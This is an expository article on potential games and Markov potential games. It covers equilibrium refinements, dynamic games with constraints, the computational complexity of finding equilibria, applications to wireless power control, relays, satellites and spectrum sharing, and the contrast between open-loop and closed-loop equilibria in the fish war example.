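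Game theorists have tried to discard the less sensible equilibria by refining the definition. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, for example, must survive when every agent has a tiny chance of picking any action by mistake. If the two agents above received nothing when both chose option 2, that would still be an equilibrium, since neither could earn anything by moving alone. But the slightest chance that the other agent picks option 1 would make option 1 the better choice. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this type to introduce the refinement. Perfect equilibrium does not always single out the maximisers. With the original payoff of 1 for both choosing option 2, a small chance of a mistake would not make either agent move, so the inferior equilibrium survives.

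### One control problem in place of many

When actions are continuous quantities, such as transmission power or an amount of water, the natural tool is optimal control, the study of how to steer a changing system to maximise one objective. In the 1970s W. Davis Dechert asked when the equations that describe a system's path over time are the optimality conditions of some control problem, and he later extended the question to games. In 1994 Margaret Slade asked whether competing firms jointly maximise a single function and, if so, which one. David González-Sánchez and Onésimo Hernández-Lerma developed the theory for games over time in the 2010s. Their method required that an agent's action can be calculated from the current state and the next one, and neither they nor their predecessors dealt explicitly with limits on states and actions.

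*Dynamic Potential Games with Constraints* (Zazo, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues, 2015) removed both restrictions, because devices in a communications network have finite batteries and links have finite capacity. In its model, the state $s_t$ is a list of quantities, such as battery levels, and the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the actions. The agents are open-loop, meaning that each chooses its whole sequence of actions to maximise its discounted payoff, taking the other agents' sequences as given. A game among n such agents is a set of n control problems, each of which depends on the solutions of all the others.

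Zazo and colleagues give two tests for whether one control problem can replace them all. The simpler test asks whether every agent's payoff splits into a common part and a part that contains neither the agent's own action nor the state components that enter its payoff:

$$r_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\theta_i(s_{-i},a_{-i}).$$

This applies the split into potential and dummy term to a single period. Because the agents are open-loop, agent i cannot influence $\theta_i$ by provoking a reaction from the others. Such reactions ruled out a potential for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

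The test also requires that agent i's actions not affect the components in $s_{-i}$ in later periods, a condition Zazo and colleagues do not spell out. Suppose a factory earns a − a²/2 from an output of a, and each unit of output puts one unit of pollution into a river in the next period. A fishery downstream loses 1 for each unit of pollution s. The payoffs pass the test with φ = a − a²/2 − s, because the pollution does not enter the factory's payoff. With γ = 0.9, maximising the discounted total of φ gives an output of 0.1, but the factory would do better with an output of 1, so the solution is not an equilibrium. The test is reliable if no agent can affect a state component that does not enter its own payoff.

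A payoff may split in this way without looking as if it does, so the other test uses derivatives. List all the actions and state components as variables $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and let $F_k$ be the slope, in the variable $z_k$, of the payoff of the agent to whom $z_k$ belongs. An action belongs to the agent who chooses it. A state component belongs to every agent whose payoff it enters, and all their payoffs must have the same slope in it. A common function φ with these slopes exists if

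$$\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial z_l}=\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial z_k}\quad\text{for every pair of variables.}$$

For two actions, this means that agent j's action changes the marginal payoff of agent i's action by exactly as much as agent i's changes that of agent j's. A surveyor who knows the slope of the ground in every direction at every point has the same problem of deciding whether the slopes fit together into one hill. If they do, the height of the hill at any point is the sum of the slopes along a path that leads there:

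$$\phi(z)=\int_0^1\sum_k F_k(\zeta(\lambda))\,\frac{d\zeta_k}{d\lambda}\,d\lambda,$$

where the path ζ runs from a fixed reference point to z. The matching derivatives guarantee that every path gives the same answer.

Boats that choose their fishing effort, with a catch equal to effort times stock, fail this test. The slope of a boat's payoff in the stock is its own effort, which generally differs from boat to boat. Two farms that pump $a_1$ and $a_2$ units of water from a reservoir at level s could pass it, with payoffs such as

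$$r_1=6a_1-a_1^2-a_1a_2+s,\qquad r_2=5a_2-a_2^2-a_1a_2+s.$$

Each farm's pumping gets in the way of the other's, and both benefit equally from a high water level. The two cross-derivatives in the actions are both −1, the slopes in s are both 1, and all the other cross-derivatives are zero. Integrating along a straight line from zero gives

$$\phi=6a_1+5a_2-a_1^2-a_2^2-a_1a_2+s.$$

The interference and the water level each appear once in φ but twice in the farms' total payoff, so maximising φ is not the same as maximising the total.

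Suppose that a quarter of the water carries over to the next period, that 10 units flow in, and that γ = 0.8. A unit pumped today lowers the level by 1 in the next period, by 1/4 in the one after, and so on, for a total discounted loss of exactly 1. In the single control problem, each action should therefore rise until the slope of φ in that action falls to 1. This gives $6-2a_1-a_2=1$ and $5-a_1-2a_2=1$, so farm 1 pumps 2 units per period and farm 2 pumps 1. If farm 1 takes $a_2=1$ as given, its own optimality condition is the first equation, so it would choose 2 on its own. Likewise, if farm 2 takes $a_1=2$ as given, its condition is the second equation, so it would choose 1.

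Zazo and colleagues' theorem says that this works in general. If the game has a potential of this kind, and payoffs, transitions and constraints are smooth enough, then any solution of

$$\max\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to the transitions and constraints}$$

is an open-loop Nash equilibrium. To see why, let one agent change its sequence of actions while the others keep theirs and all the constraints still hold. The discounted total of φ cannot rise, because it was at its maximum. The agent's payoff differs from that total only by the discounted sum of $\theta_i$, which the agent cannot affect, so its payoff cannot rise either. The theorem also answers the question of whether an equilibrium exists at all, since the control problem has a solution if φ is continuous and the constraints keep states and actions within bounds. *Open-loop potential difference games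 with inequality constraints* (2020) turns the theorem into a definition: a game belongs to the class if the optimal solution of some single control problem is an open-loop equilibrium of the game.

Zazo and colleagues prove this by comparing optimality conditions, and the comparison shows which equilibria the method misses. Each constraint has a multiplier, which is roughly how much the decision-maker's objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed by one unit. In the game, each agent may have a different multiplier for the capacity of a shared link, but the control problem has only one. Solving the control problem can therefore find only equilibria in which all the agents have the same multiplier for each shared constraint.

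The theorem also applies to the global optimum of the control problem. If a numerical solver stops at a local optimum, that rules out gains from small deviations only. An agent might still gain from a large deviation, unless its total payoff is concave in its own actions, meaning that each further increase in an action brings a smaller gain.

### The size of the joint problem

For finite games, a stage potential φ reduces the search for an equilibrium to a Markov decision process in which one imaginary planner picks the joint action. Let W(s) be the highest discounted total of φ that the planner can reach from state s. It satisfies

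$$W(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration works here because the one-step problem has a single value, and with γ = 0.9 the error falls tenfold in about 22 sweeps through the states. Choosing a joint action that attains the maximum in each state gives a deterministic equilibrium. With only a few agents, this takes much less computation than solving a general Markov game, which is hard even with two agents.

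The planner's table grows exponentially with the number of agents. Leonardos and colleagues ran experiments on a game with eight agents, four facilities and two states, which has 4⁸ = 65,536 joint actions in every state. A ninth agent would make it 262,144. The eight agents' policies consist of only 64 probabilities. Symmetry can shrink the table. In this game only the number of agents at each facility matters, and eight agents can split over four facilities in just 165 ways. But agents with different batteries, routes or destinations are not interchangeable.

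The planner also chooses one joint action when several are optimal, which separate agents cannot do without communicating. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a game as one joint decision preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action the agents will pick. In the one-shot game with two links, three joint actions minimise the potential, each with a different user on B. If each user follows a different one of the three, all of them can end up on A.

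Improving one agent's policy at a time avoids the table. The agents start with any deterministic policies. An agent that can gain by changing its policy switches to a deterministic best response, found by solving its decision process with the others' policies fixed. This repeats until no agent can gain. In the experiment of Leonardos and colleagues, each of these decision processes would have two states and four actions. Like the improving moves in a congestion game, these switches must end at an equilibrium.

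A guarantee that the switches eventually end means little in practice, because eight agents with four choices in each of two states have about 4.3 billion joint deterministic policies. A much better bound holds for two agents and one state. Once agent 1 has moved to an action and agent 2 has given its best response, the potential is as high as it can be while agent 1 plays that action. Later moves raise the potential further, so agent 1 never returns to that action. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) uses this reasoning to show that the number of moves is at most proportional to the agents' number of actions. With many agents the argument fails, and the number of moves can be exponential.

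### Why exact equilibria are hard to compute

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a faster method than step-by-step improvement exists. The relevant class for pure equilibria is PLS, short for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, one efficient program scores each candidate solution, and another computes a successor to it. The task is to find a candidate whose successor does not score higher. A solution always exists, because scores cannot rise forever among finitely many candidates. But the number of candidates is exponential in the length of the problem's description, so following the successors may take exponentially long.

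Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game fits this description. The candidates are the joint actions, the score is Rosenthal's potential with its sign reversed, and the successor is the joint action that results from one agent's improving move. In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that the problem is PLS-complete, meaning it is in PLS and an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every other problem in the class.

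The link between games and local search is easiest to see in local max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a weighted network into two sides so that moving any single point does not increase the total weight of the links between the sides. This becomes a game if each point is an agent that chooses a side and earns the weight of its links to the other side. When one agent moves, its payoff and the total weight between the sides change by the same amount, so the total is a potential. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the solutions of local max-cut, which researchers already knew to be PLS-complete.

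Some congestion games avoid this difficulty. If each agent uses just one resource, as with the two links, best responses reach an equilibrium in polynomially many moves. The same paper by Fabrikant and his co-authors also covers networks in which all agents travel between the same two points and delays do not fall as traffic grows. Its method replaces each link with parallel links that carry one agent each, with delays equal to those the original link has with one agent, two agents, and so on. Sending everyone across so that the sum of the new links' delays is smallest then minimises Rosenthal's potential, and standard flow algorithms find this routing quickly. For three agents and two links, the copies of A have delays 1, 2 and 3, and those of B have delays 2, 4 and 6. The smallest sum for three copies is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is the potential at the equilibrium.

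Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to perfect equilibria. In potential games with a compact description, finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete, so it is no harder than finding an ordinary pure equilibrium. Checking a proposed equilibrium can be harder than finding one. They proved that it is NP-hard to verify that a given pure joint strategy is a perfect equilibrium, even with three agents who always receive identical payoffs.

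Finding a mixed equilibrium of a potential game is no harder than finding a pure one, because every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium and an algorithm may return either. The relevant class is CLS, short for continuous local search. A CLS problem consists of a continuous function p on a box of real numbers, a continuous rule g that maps each point of the box to a point in the box, and a permitted error ε. The task is to find a point x at which the rule lowers p by no more than ε. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that CLS consists of exactly those problems that are in both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding equilibria in general games. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a potential game is in PPAD because of Nash's existence theorem and in PLS because of the potential, so it is in CLS.

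Such an equilibrium is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the potential Φ, where no small permitted change in any agent's probabilities improves Φ to first order. Φ is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so its slope in the probability of an action measures what the agent would gain by using that action more. If every slope is zero or points out of the permitted range, no agent can gain. Maxima are KKT points, but so are the other mixed equilibria, including the one with probability 5/6 on link A.

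Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. They had to build games whose equilibria reveal the flat points of an arbitrary landscape, and the main obstacle was that a mixed strategy is spread over many points. Their device is imitation. One group of agents chooses a point x, another chooses a point y, and all of them receive

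$$-\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\epsilon\,\phi(x)$$

for a small ε. The wish to match the other group keeps both groups' choices close together. If φ slopes upwards where they gather, a small step up the slope gains an amount proportional to the step and costs only its square, so an agent would take it. The groups can therefore rest only where no such step is available. The rest of the proof turns this game into one in which every agent has few actions and payoffs have a short description.

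The resulting games were still rather artificial, because agents interacted five at a time and the resources did not form a network of routes. In 2025 Fearnley and his co-authors showed that finding a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial is CLS-complete, but their proof needed squared variables. These cannot occur in the potential of a game between pairs of agents, which is linear in each agent's probabilities. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extends the result to such games by replacing each square with the product of two copies of the variable and adding control variables to the potential. If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1 at a KKT point, the two copies match and give a solution of the original problem. Otherwise the control variables are all 0 or 1 and solve a separate local search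 problem, from which a solution of the original problem can be recovered.

As a result, finding an exact mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete even when agents choose routes through a network and the delay on each link is proportional to the number of its users. The hardness carries over to Markov potential games because they include games with a single state. Completeness is evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't rule out an efficient method for the whole class.

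Babichenko and Rubinstein prove a lower bound on communication that needs no such assumption. In their setting, each agent has unlimited computing power but knows only its own payoffs, and the agents exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. For n agents with two actions each, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least exponentially in √n, even if a mixed equilibrium is enough. So no process in which agents initially know only their own payoffs is guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium quickly in every potential game.

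### Why approximate equilibria are easier

When an agent that can gain more than ε switches to a best response, the potential Φ rises by more than ε. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Φ differs by at most n between any two joint actions of n agents, because changing one agent's action at a time takes at most n steps and each step changes Φ by at most 1. The agents therefore reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within n/ε such switches. In a Markov game with discount factor γ, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the bound becomes n/((1 − γ)ε) switches, with gains averaged over the starting states. For eight agents, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (1% of the largest possible value), the bound is 800 switches. Each switch requires solving a one-agent problem.

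This is compatible with the hardness results because those results concern extremely small errors. The bound on the number of moves is polynomial in 1/ε, but it doubles with every additional binary digit of accuracy. Fifty more digits take only fifty more symbols to write down, but they multiply the bound by about 10¹⁵. Babichenko and Rubinstein's congestion games are hard to solve to within exponentially small errors, and they note that an error of one over a polynomial in the size of the game is easy to reach. In general Markov games, even a fixed error is hard to reach, so when there are many agents, a potential helps most with approximation.

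Learning methods benefit in the same way. In the analysis of Leonardos and colleagues, agents who each follow the gradient of their own value reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to 1/ε for a variant of the method, under further assumptions. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) proves bounds that grow polynomially with the number of agents, whereas the planner's table grows exponentially.

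An approximate equilibrium may still be far from any exact one, because ε limits how much an agent can gain by changing its policy, not how much the policy would have to change to reach an exact equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues show that in some potential games with only three agents, guaranteeing that an approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one requires a doubly exponentially small ε, on the order of 1/2^(2ⁿ) for a game whose description has length about n.

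## How do users of a telecommunications network fit the model?

Suppose two phones send data to one base station at the same time and on the same frequency, so that each signal interferes with the other. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the strengths at which the signals arrive, measured in units of the background noise. Claude Shannon's formula gives phone 1 a data rate equal to the logarithm of one plus its signal divided by noise plus interference. Putting everything over a common denominator splits this rate in two:

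$$R_1=\log\left(1+\frac{p_1}{1+p_2}\right)=\log(1+p_1+p_2)-\log(1+p_2).$$

Each phone's rate is the logarithm of one plus the total received power, minus the logarithm of one plus the power received from the other phones. The first term is the potential, because it is the same for every phone. The second is the dummy term, because it contains only the other phones' power, which the phone cannot affect. This split works for any number of phones.

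Suppose phone 1's signal arrives with power 4 and phone 2's with power 1, and each phone can be on or off. If rates are calculated with natural logarithms, a rate of 1 is about 1.44 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

| Phones on | Rate of phone 1 | Rate of phone 2 | Sum of the rates | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only phone 1 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| only phone 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
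| both | 1.099 | 0.182 | 1.281 | 1.792 |

If phone 1 is on and phone 2 switches on, phone 2's rate rises by 0.182 and the potential rises by the same amount, from 1.609 to 1.792. The sum of the rates falls from 1.609 to 1.281, because phone 1 loses 0.511. More power raises a phone's own rate whatever the other phone does, so the only equilibrium has both phones on.

When both phones are on, the potential is also the total rate that a more elaborate base station could achieve. It could decode phone 2 first, treating phone 1 as noise, at a rate of 0.182. It could then subtract phone 2's signal and decode phone 1 as if it were alone, at a rate of 1.609. The two rates add up to 1.792, the value of the potential. The base station in the game has no such decoder, so each phone suffers the full interference of the other.

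The split into potential and dummy term relies on both signals arriving at the same receiver, but two neighbouring Wi-Fi networks have separate receivers. Suppose each network receives its own signal at power 4, the first also picks up the second's signal at power 1, and a wall shields the second from the first. Both networks start off. Network 1 switches on, then network 2, and then they switch off in the same order. At each step, the reward of the network that switches changes, by 1.609, 1.609, −1.099 and −1.609 in turn. These changes add up to 0.511 instead of zero, so this game has no exact potential. *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (2026) treats such networks as a game in which each one chooses its transmit power and the signal level above which it regards the channel as busy. Each network sees only its own reward. According to the paper, standard learning methods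 typically lead to Nash equilibria, which are often inefficient when transmitters interfere with one another.

### Phones with batteries

With unlimited energy, every phone simply transmits at full power. Zazo and colleagues, whose theorem replaces such a game with one control problem, made the choice harder by giving each user a battery. The state of the game is the list of battery levels $b_1,\dots,b_n$. If user i transmits with power $a_i$, its battery falls by a fixed multiple of $a_i$, and its signal arrives with power $g_ia_i$, where $g_i$ is the gain of its channel. In each period the user receives its rate plus a small reward c for each unit of charge it still has:

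$$r_i=\log\left(1+\frac{g_ia_i}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}g_ja_j}\right)+c\,b_i.$$

The potential is the logarithm of one plus the total received power, plus the reward for all the stored charge:

$$\phi=\log\Big(1+\sum_j g_ja_j\Big)+c\sum_j b_j.$$

The difference between $r_i$ and φ contains only the other users' powers and batteries. User i's transmissions never drain another user's battery, so user i cannot affect this difference in later periods either. Zazo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their derivative test. User j's power changes the marginal value of user i's power by $-g_ig_j/(1+\sum_k g_ka_k)^2$, which stays the same if i and j are swapped.

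Zazo and colleagues simulated four users with gains of 2.019, 1.002, 0.514 and 0.308. Each battery started at 33, each user could transmit at a power of up to 5, and each unit of power used one unit of charge. The reward c was 0.001 and the discount factor 0.95. In the equilibrium they found, the users transmit in order of channel strength, each waiting until those with stronger channels have emptied their batteries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* reuses the four numbers in a version with random fading, where each user's power depends on its current battery level. That paper lists them as power gains, whereas Zazo and colleagues list them as amplitudes, which would have to be squared to give power gains. The order of the users is the same either way, and the figures below treat the numbers as power gains.

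All four batteries run out because stored charge is worth little. A unit of charge kept forever yields a discounted total of 0.019, while the weakest user's rate rises by up to 0.308 per unit of power when no other user transmits.

The reason the users take turns is less obvious, because the potential does not directly penalise interference. Its first term depends only on the total received power. If c were zero, all four users could transmit at once, each supplying a fixed share of that total in every period, and the potential would be as high as when they take turns. Both arrangements would be equilibria, but transmitting at once would give the users lower rates.

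In this example, a reward of one thousandth per unit of stored charge selects an orderly schedule from many equilibria. The weakest user uses about 3.2 units of charge to deliver one unit of received power, while the strongest uses about 0.5. Postponing the weakest user's transmission therefore keeps more charge in the batteries for longer, so the strongest user transmits first in the solution to the control problem.

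Discounting makes early rates count for more, so each user starts its turn at its highest power and then gradually lowers it. While the strongest user transmits, the quantity (1 + its received power) falls by roughly 5% per period, in line with the discount factor.

### Relays that run dry

The second network has two users, each sending data to its own destination through two layers of relays. Each layer has two relays, and the data must pass through one of them, so each user has four possible paths. A user's action is the amount of data it sends along each path. Every relay has a battery that starts at 1 and loses 0.05 for each unit of data the relay forwards. In each layer, one relay can carry 0.5 units per period and the other only 0.15. Each destination can receive 0.4.

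If user i sends $f_i$ units in total, it receives $\sqrt{0.001+f_i}$ plus the sum of the four battery levels. The square root makes each further unit of data worth less than the one before. The batteries belong to the network, but both users benefit equally from keeping them charged, like the two farms that shared a reservoir. The potential therefore contains both square roots and the battery levels once:

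$$\phi=\sqrt{0.001+f_1}+\sqrt{0.001+f_2}+b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4.$$

The users send less than the larger relays and the destinations could handle. A unit of data passes through two relays and uses 0.1 units of charge. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing that charge forever reduces each user's discounted payoff by 0.9. A user therefore has no reason to send more than about 0.31 units per period, even if the relays never ran out of charge. Each user ignores the equal loss it causes the other user.

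In the equilibrium that Zazo and colleagues computed, the two small relays operate at their full capacity of 0.15 from the start. The two large ones stay below their limit and run out of charge at around period 70, which implies an average flow of about 0.29 through each. After that, the only remaining path runs through the small relays, so the two users share a flow of 0.15, down from an average of about 0.44. The small relays lose only 0.0075 units of charge per period, so they last about 133 periods in all, and the game ends when they run out.

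### Two scheduling games

In the other two games, the users have unlimited energy but their channel quality varies over time. The aim is for the users' own incentives to produce a schedule, which is a rule for who transmits when.

The first game concerns proportional fairness, a compromise between a high total rate and a minimum level of service for everyone. The state consists of each user's average rate so far, and each user maximises the discounted total of its own average. Zazo and colleagues take the sum of the users' averages as the potential. A user's payoff is this sum minus the others' averages, which contain neither the user's own power nor its own average, so the game passes the simpler test.

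But the test is misleading here, as it was with the factory and the fishery, because each user's transmissions interfere with the others' and lower their average rates. Maximising the sum of the averages makes each user account for the interference it causes, although its own payoff gives it no reason to.

In the simulation, the two users avoid interfering with each other, and both come close to the highest average rates their channels allow. This schedule is efficient but not an equilibrium, because a user that holds back has no battery to save and could raise its own average rate by transmitting at full power. The same conflict appears in the two-phone example, where the sum of the rates is highest when phone 2 stays silent, but phone 2 gains 0.182 by switching on.

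The game has a different exact potential. All the users' averages weight past periods in the same way, so the identity for the base station still applies, and the potential is the running average of the logarithm of one plus the total received power. This potential is highest when every user always transmits at full power, which is the equilibrium of the game.

In the equal-rate game, the state is each user's total rate so far, $x_i$. A user earns its current rate, with weight 0.1, and loses the squared difference between its total and each other user's total, with weight 0.9. The proposed potential is

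$$\phi=0.1\,\log\Big(1+\sum_i g_ia_i\Big)-0.9\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

With two users there is only one squared difference, and it enters both payoffs, so φ is an exact potential. With three, φ also includes the squared difference between users 2 and 3, which is not in user 1's payoff but can change with user 1's interference. The formula therefore generally fails, for the same reason as in the proportional-fair game. Zazo and colleagues simulated only two users, so this problem does not affect their result. In their simulation, the user with the weaker channel tries to reach its highest rate, and the other lowers its power to match it. Their final rates are very similar and much lower than in the first game.

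### How the equilibria were computed

Zazo and colleagues solved the battery and relay games by convex optimisation. This works because the potentials are concave, the constraints are linear and the batteries eventually run out. The game stops changing once they do, so a problem with finitely many periods can replace the infinite one. In a concave problem every local maximum is also a global one, and standard software finds one quickly even though powers and flows are continuous quantities.

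The scheduling games are neither concave nor finite, so Zazo and colleagues used value iteration. They assumed that the channels repeat the same pattern every 20 periods and added the position in this cycle to the state. With two users and 30 levels for each user's rate, there were 30² × 20 = 18,000 states. Each user had 20 power levels, which gave 400 joint actions. A third user would raise the totals to 540,000 states and 8,000 joint actions, and each sweep through the states would take 600 times as much work.

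All the computation was centralised. For the relay game, the network's designer would run the solver before the network goes into operation. For the scheduling games, a central unit would need to know every user's channel, power and rate. Zazo and colleagues note that distributed algorithms exist for problems in which users share no constraints and no part of the state, but that they are hard to devise for other cases.

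### Channel access, spectrum sharing and task offloading since 2025

Some recent network models have been proven to have a potential. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* assumes a potential for its general theory, then verifies it for a small channel-access game. Two users share a channel for six periods, and each has a queue that holds at most one packet. In every period, a user receives a reward of 0.5, plus 0.3 if it transmits a packet from its queue. It loses 0.15 for any transmission and another 0.35 if both users transmit.

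When both users have a packet to send, a user who transmits alone gets 0.65 and the one who waits gets 0.5, but if both transmit, each gets 0.3. One of them should therefore wait, and each would prefer it to be the other. The potential is the sum of both users' own earnings and costs, with the interference penalty counted once. If the first user is transmitting and the second does too, the second user's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the potential falls by the same 0.2, from 0.15 to −0.05.

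The proof also requires that neither user's actions affect the other's queue. In this model a transmitted packet gets through with probability 0.8 whether or not the other user is transmitting, so a collision penalizes both users but never causes packet loss. On a real channel, collisions lose packets, so one user's transmissions would keep the other's queue full, and the difference between a user's payoff and this potential would no longer be a dummy term.

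The two users learned separately, each from readings of its own queue that were correct only 55% of the time. Within about 20 updates, the most that either user could gain by changing only its own policy fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The remaining possible gain was smaller when the users' policies could use a longer memory of past readings and actions.

Batteries matter even more in space, where satellites pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit and must run on stored energy. *Hierarchical Battery-Aware Game Algorithm for ISL Power Allocation in LEO Mega-Constellations* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the power that satellites use for the links between them. Each satellite's payoff includes a penalty that grows without limit as its charge nears a safe minimum. The paper proves that the game has an exact potential that is strictly concave, so there is only one equilibrium in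 which all satellites give the same weight to a shared constraint. The proof assumes that the links do not interfere with one another and that conditions hardly change while the satellites settle on their power levels. The result therefore describes a series of separate games, one for each time slot, more closely than a single game over the whole orbit.

In simulations of 172 satellites from one part of the Starlink network, the method achieved an energy sustainability rate of 100% in all ten runs, against 12.6% for a method with a fixed power limit. The method broke the rules on data flow in 7.62% of cases, against 0.15% for another game-based method adapted for the comparison. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to letting the satellites decide separately. The computation took less than 75 milliseconds per time slot with 5,000 satellites.

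The survey *Incentive Mechanism Design for Resource Management in Satellite Networks* (2026) lists two more games that researchers have proved to have an exact potential. In one, aircraft choose which passing satellite to connect to. In the other, ground users choose a channel and a transmit power in spectrum they share with a satellite system, and the proof guarantees at least one pure equilibrium.

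Ding proves the property for load balancers, the devices that spread incoming requests over servers. Each load balancer's reward measures how evenly it spreads its load, and the potential is the total fairness summed over the remaining time steps.

Other designs guarantee a potential by giving all the devices the same goal. In *Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks*, Qu, Geng and colleagues (2026) let each relay set its own power but give all of them one objective, the energy efficiency of the network. The relays have only outdated and partial information about the channels. In simulations, the policies they learned came within about 5.2% of the optimum.

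Task offloading is similar. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025), devices can send computing tasks to a nearby shared server, which becomes more congested as more devices use it. Only a device's own actions change its state, and all the devices minimise one global cost. The negative of that cost is a potential.

A model like this can have a potential even if each device pursues only its own payoff. Suppose device i receives $u_i(s_i)$ in state $s_i$ and pays d(n) whenever it is one of n devices that offload. Rosenthal's construction then gives the stage potential

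$$\phi(s,a)=\sum_i u_i(s_i)-\sum_{k=1}^{n}d(k).$$

The rest of a device's payoff depends only on the other devices, so if every device acts on its own state alone, the game is a Markov potential game. With d(k) = k − 1 and three devices offloading, each has a cost of 2 and the total cost is 6, but the potential includes a cost of only 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Devices that minimise their own costs may therefore offload more than is best for the group.

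Models that start from the general form of a Markov game need a separate check for whether they have a potential. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) models wireless providers as agents in a Markov game who compete on price or quantity while learning the demand for their services. Quantity competition has an exact potential in the textbook case where the price falls linearly with the total quantity sold, but it may not have one when customers also care about congestion on the shared spectrum.

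*Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs* (2025) models cells, each served by its own base station, that choose among channels. Each channel's quality follows its own Markov chain whether or not anyone uses it. Because the cells cannot affect these transitions, the game would be a Markov potential game if it had a potential function in every state.

But differences in quality between cells can rule out an exact potential within a state. Suppose two neighbouring cells both get nothing if they pick the same channel. Otherwise, cell 1 gets a rate of 3 on channel A and 2 on channel B, and cell 2 gets 2 on A and 1 on B. Cell 1 starts on A and cell 2 on B. Cell 1 moves to B and loses 3, cell 2 moves to A and gains 2, cell 1 moves to A and loses 2, and cell 2 returns to B and gains 1. These changes add up to −2, and an exact potential would require them to add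 up to zero. A weighted potential does exist, with changes in cell 2's rate counting five thirds as much as changes in cell 1's.

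## Does it matter whether agents react to the state of the resource?

Zazo and colleagues computed equilibria for users who plan every transmission before the game starts. But most agents who share a resource can check how much of it is left before they decide, and this can change the equilibrium a great deal.

An open-loop agent follows a fixed list of actions, while a closed-loop agent follows a policy, which chooses each action based on the current state. If there is only one agent and nothing is random, the best list and the best policy produce the same actions, because the agent can work out in advance which states its actions will lead to. With several agents, the equilibria can differ even if nothing is random, because closed-loop agents respond to the states that the others bring about. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* compares an open-loop equilibrium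 to a single path of states and actions, and a closed-loop equilibrium to a tree of paths, since each closed-loop agent must consider how the others would respond if it left the path.

### The great fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) gives the standard example. Two fishers catch $c_1$ and $c_2$ from a stock $x$, and the fish left in the water, $y=x-c_1-c_2$, grow to $y^\eta$ by the next period. Each fisher's reward in a period is the logarithm of its own catch, and future rewards are discounted by γ. The fishers affect each other only through the stock, not through prices. Let η be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. If 0.25 units are left in the water, the next stock is 0.5, and an unfished stock settles at 1.

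Suppose the fishers are open-loop, and one of them leaves a little more fish in the water today in order to catch what it grows into tomorrow. Each unit left costs the fisher $1/c_t$ in utility today and adds $\eta y_t^{\eta-1}$ units to tomorrow's stock. The other fisher's catch is already fixed, so the first fisher can take all of the extra fish. Its plan is best when the cost and the benefit balance:

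$$\frac{1}{c_t}=\gamma\,\eta\,y_t^{\eta-1}\,\frac{1}{c_{t+1}}.$$

We look for a solution in which each fisher's planned catch is always a fraction w of the stock that the plan leads to. The left side is then $1/(wx_t)$. The next stock is $y_t^\eta$, so the right side is $\gamma\eta/(wy_t)$. Setting the two equal gives $y_t=\gamma\eta x_t=0.45x_t$. The fishers therefore leave 45% of the stock and catch 55%, or 27.5% each.

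A planner who maximises the sum of the fishers' utilities faces the same trade-off, so this is also the joint optimum. The sum is a potential for the open-loop game because, if one fisher changes its plan while the other's catches stay fixed, the other's utility doesn't change. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the first fisher's utility.

Now suppose the fishers are closed-loop and each catches a fixed share w of whatever stock it finds. If one fisher leaves extra fish in the water, the other takes a share w of what they grow into, so the first fisher gets only 1 − w of the benefit:

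$$\frac{1}{c_t}=\gamma\,\eta\,y_t^{\eta-1}\,\frac{1-w}{c_{t+1}}.$$

The same substitution gives $y_t=0.45(1-w)x_t$. The fishers leave a fraction 1 − 2w of the stock, so 1 − 2w = 0.45(1 − w), and w is 0.55/1.55, or about 35.5%. Together they catch about 71% of the stock every period.

| | Fixed plans | Reacting to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock caught each period | 55% | 71% |
| Long-run stock | 0.45 | 0.29 |
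| Long-run total catch per period | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If the stock starts at 0.45, the fishers who react catch more than the others for two periods and less in every period after that.

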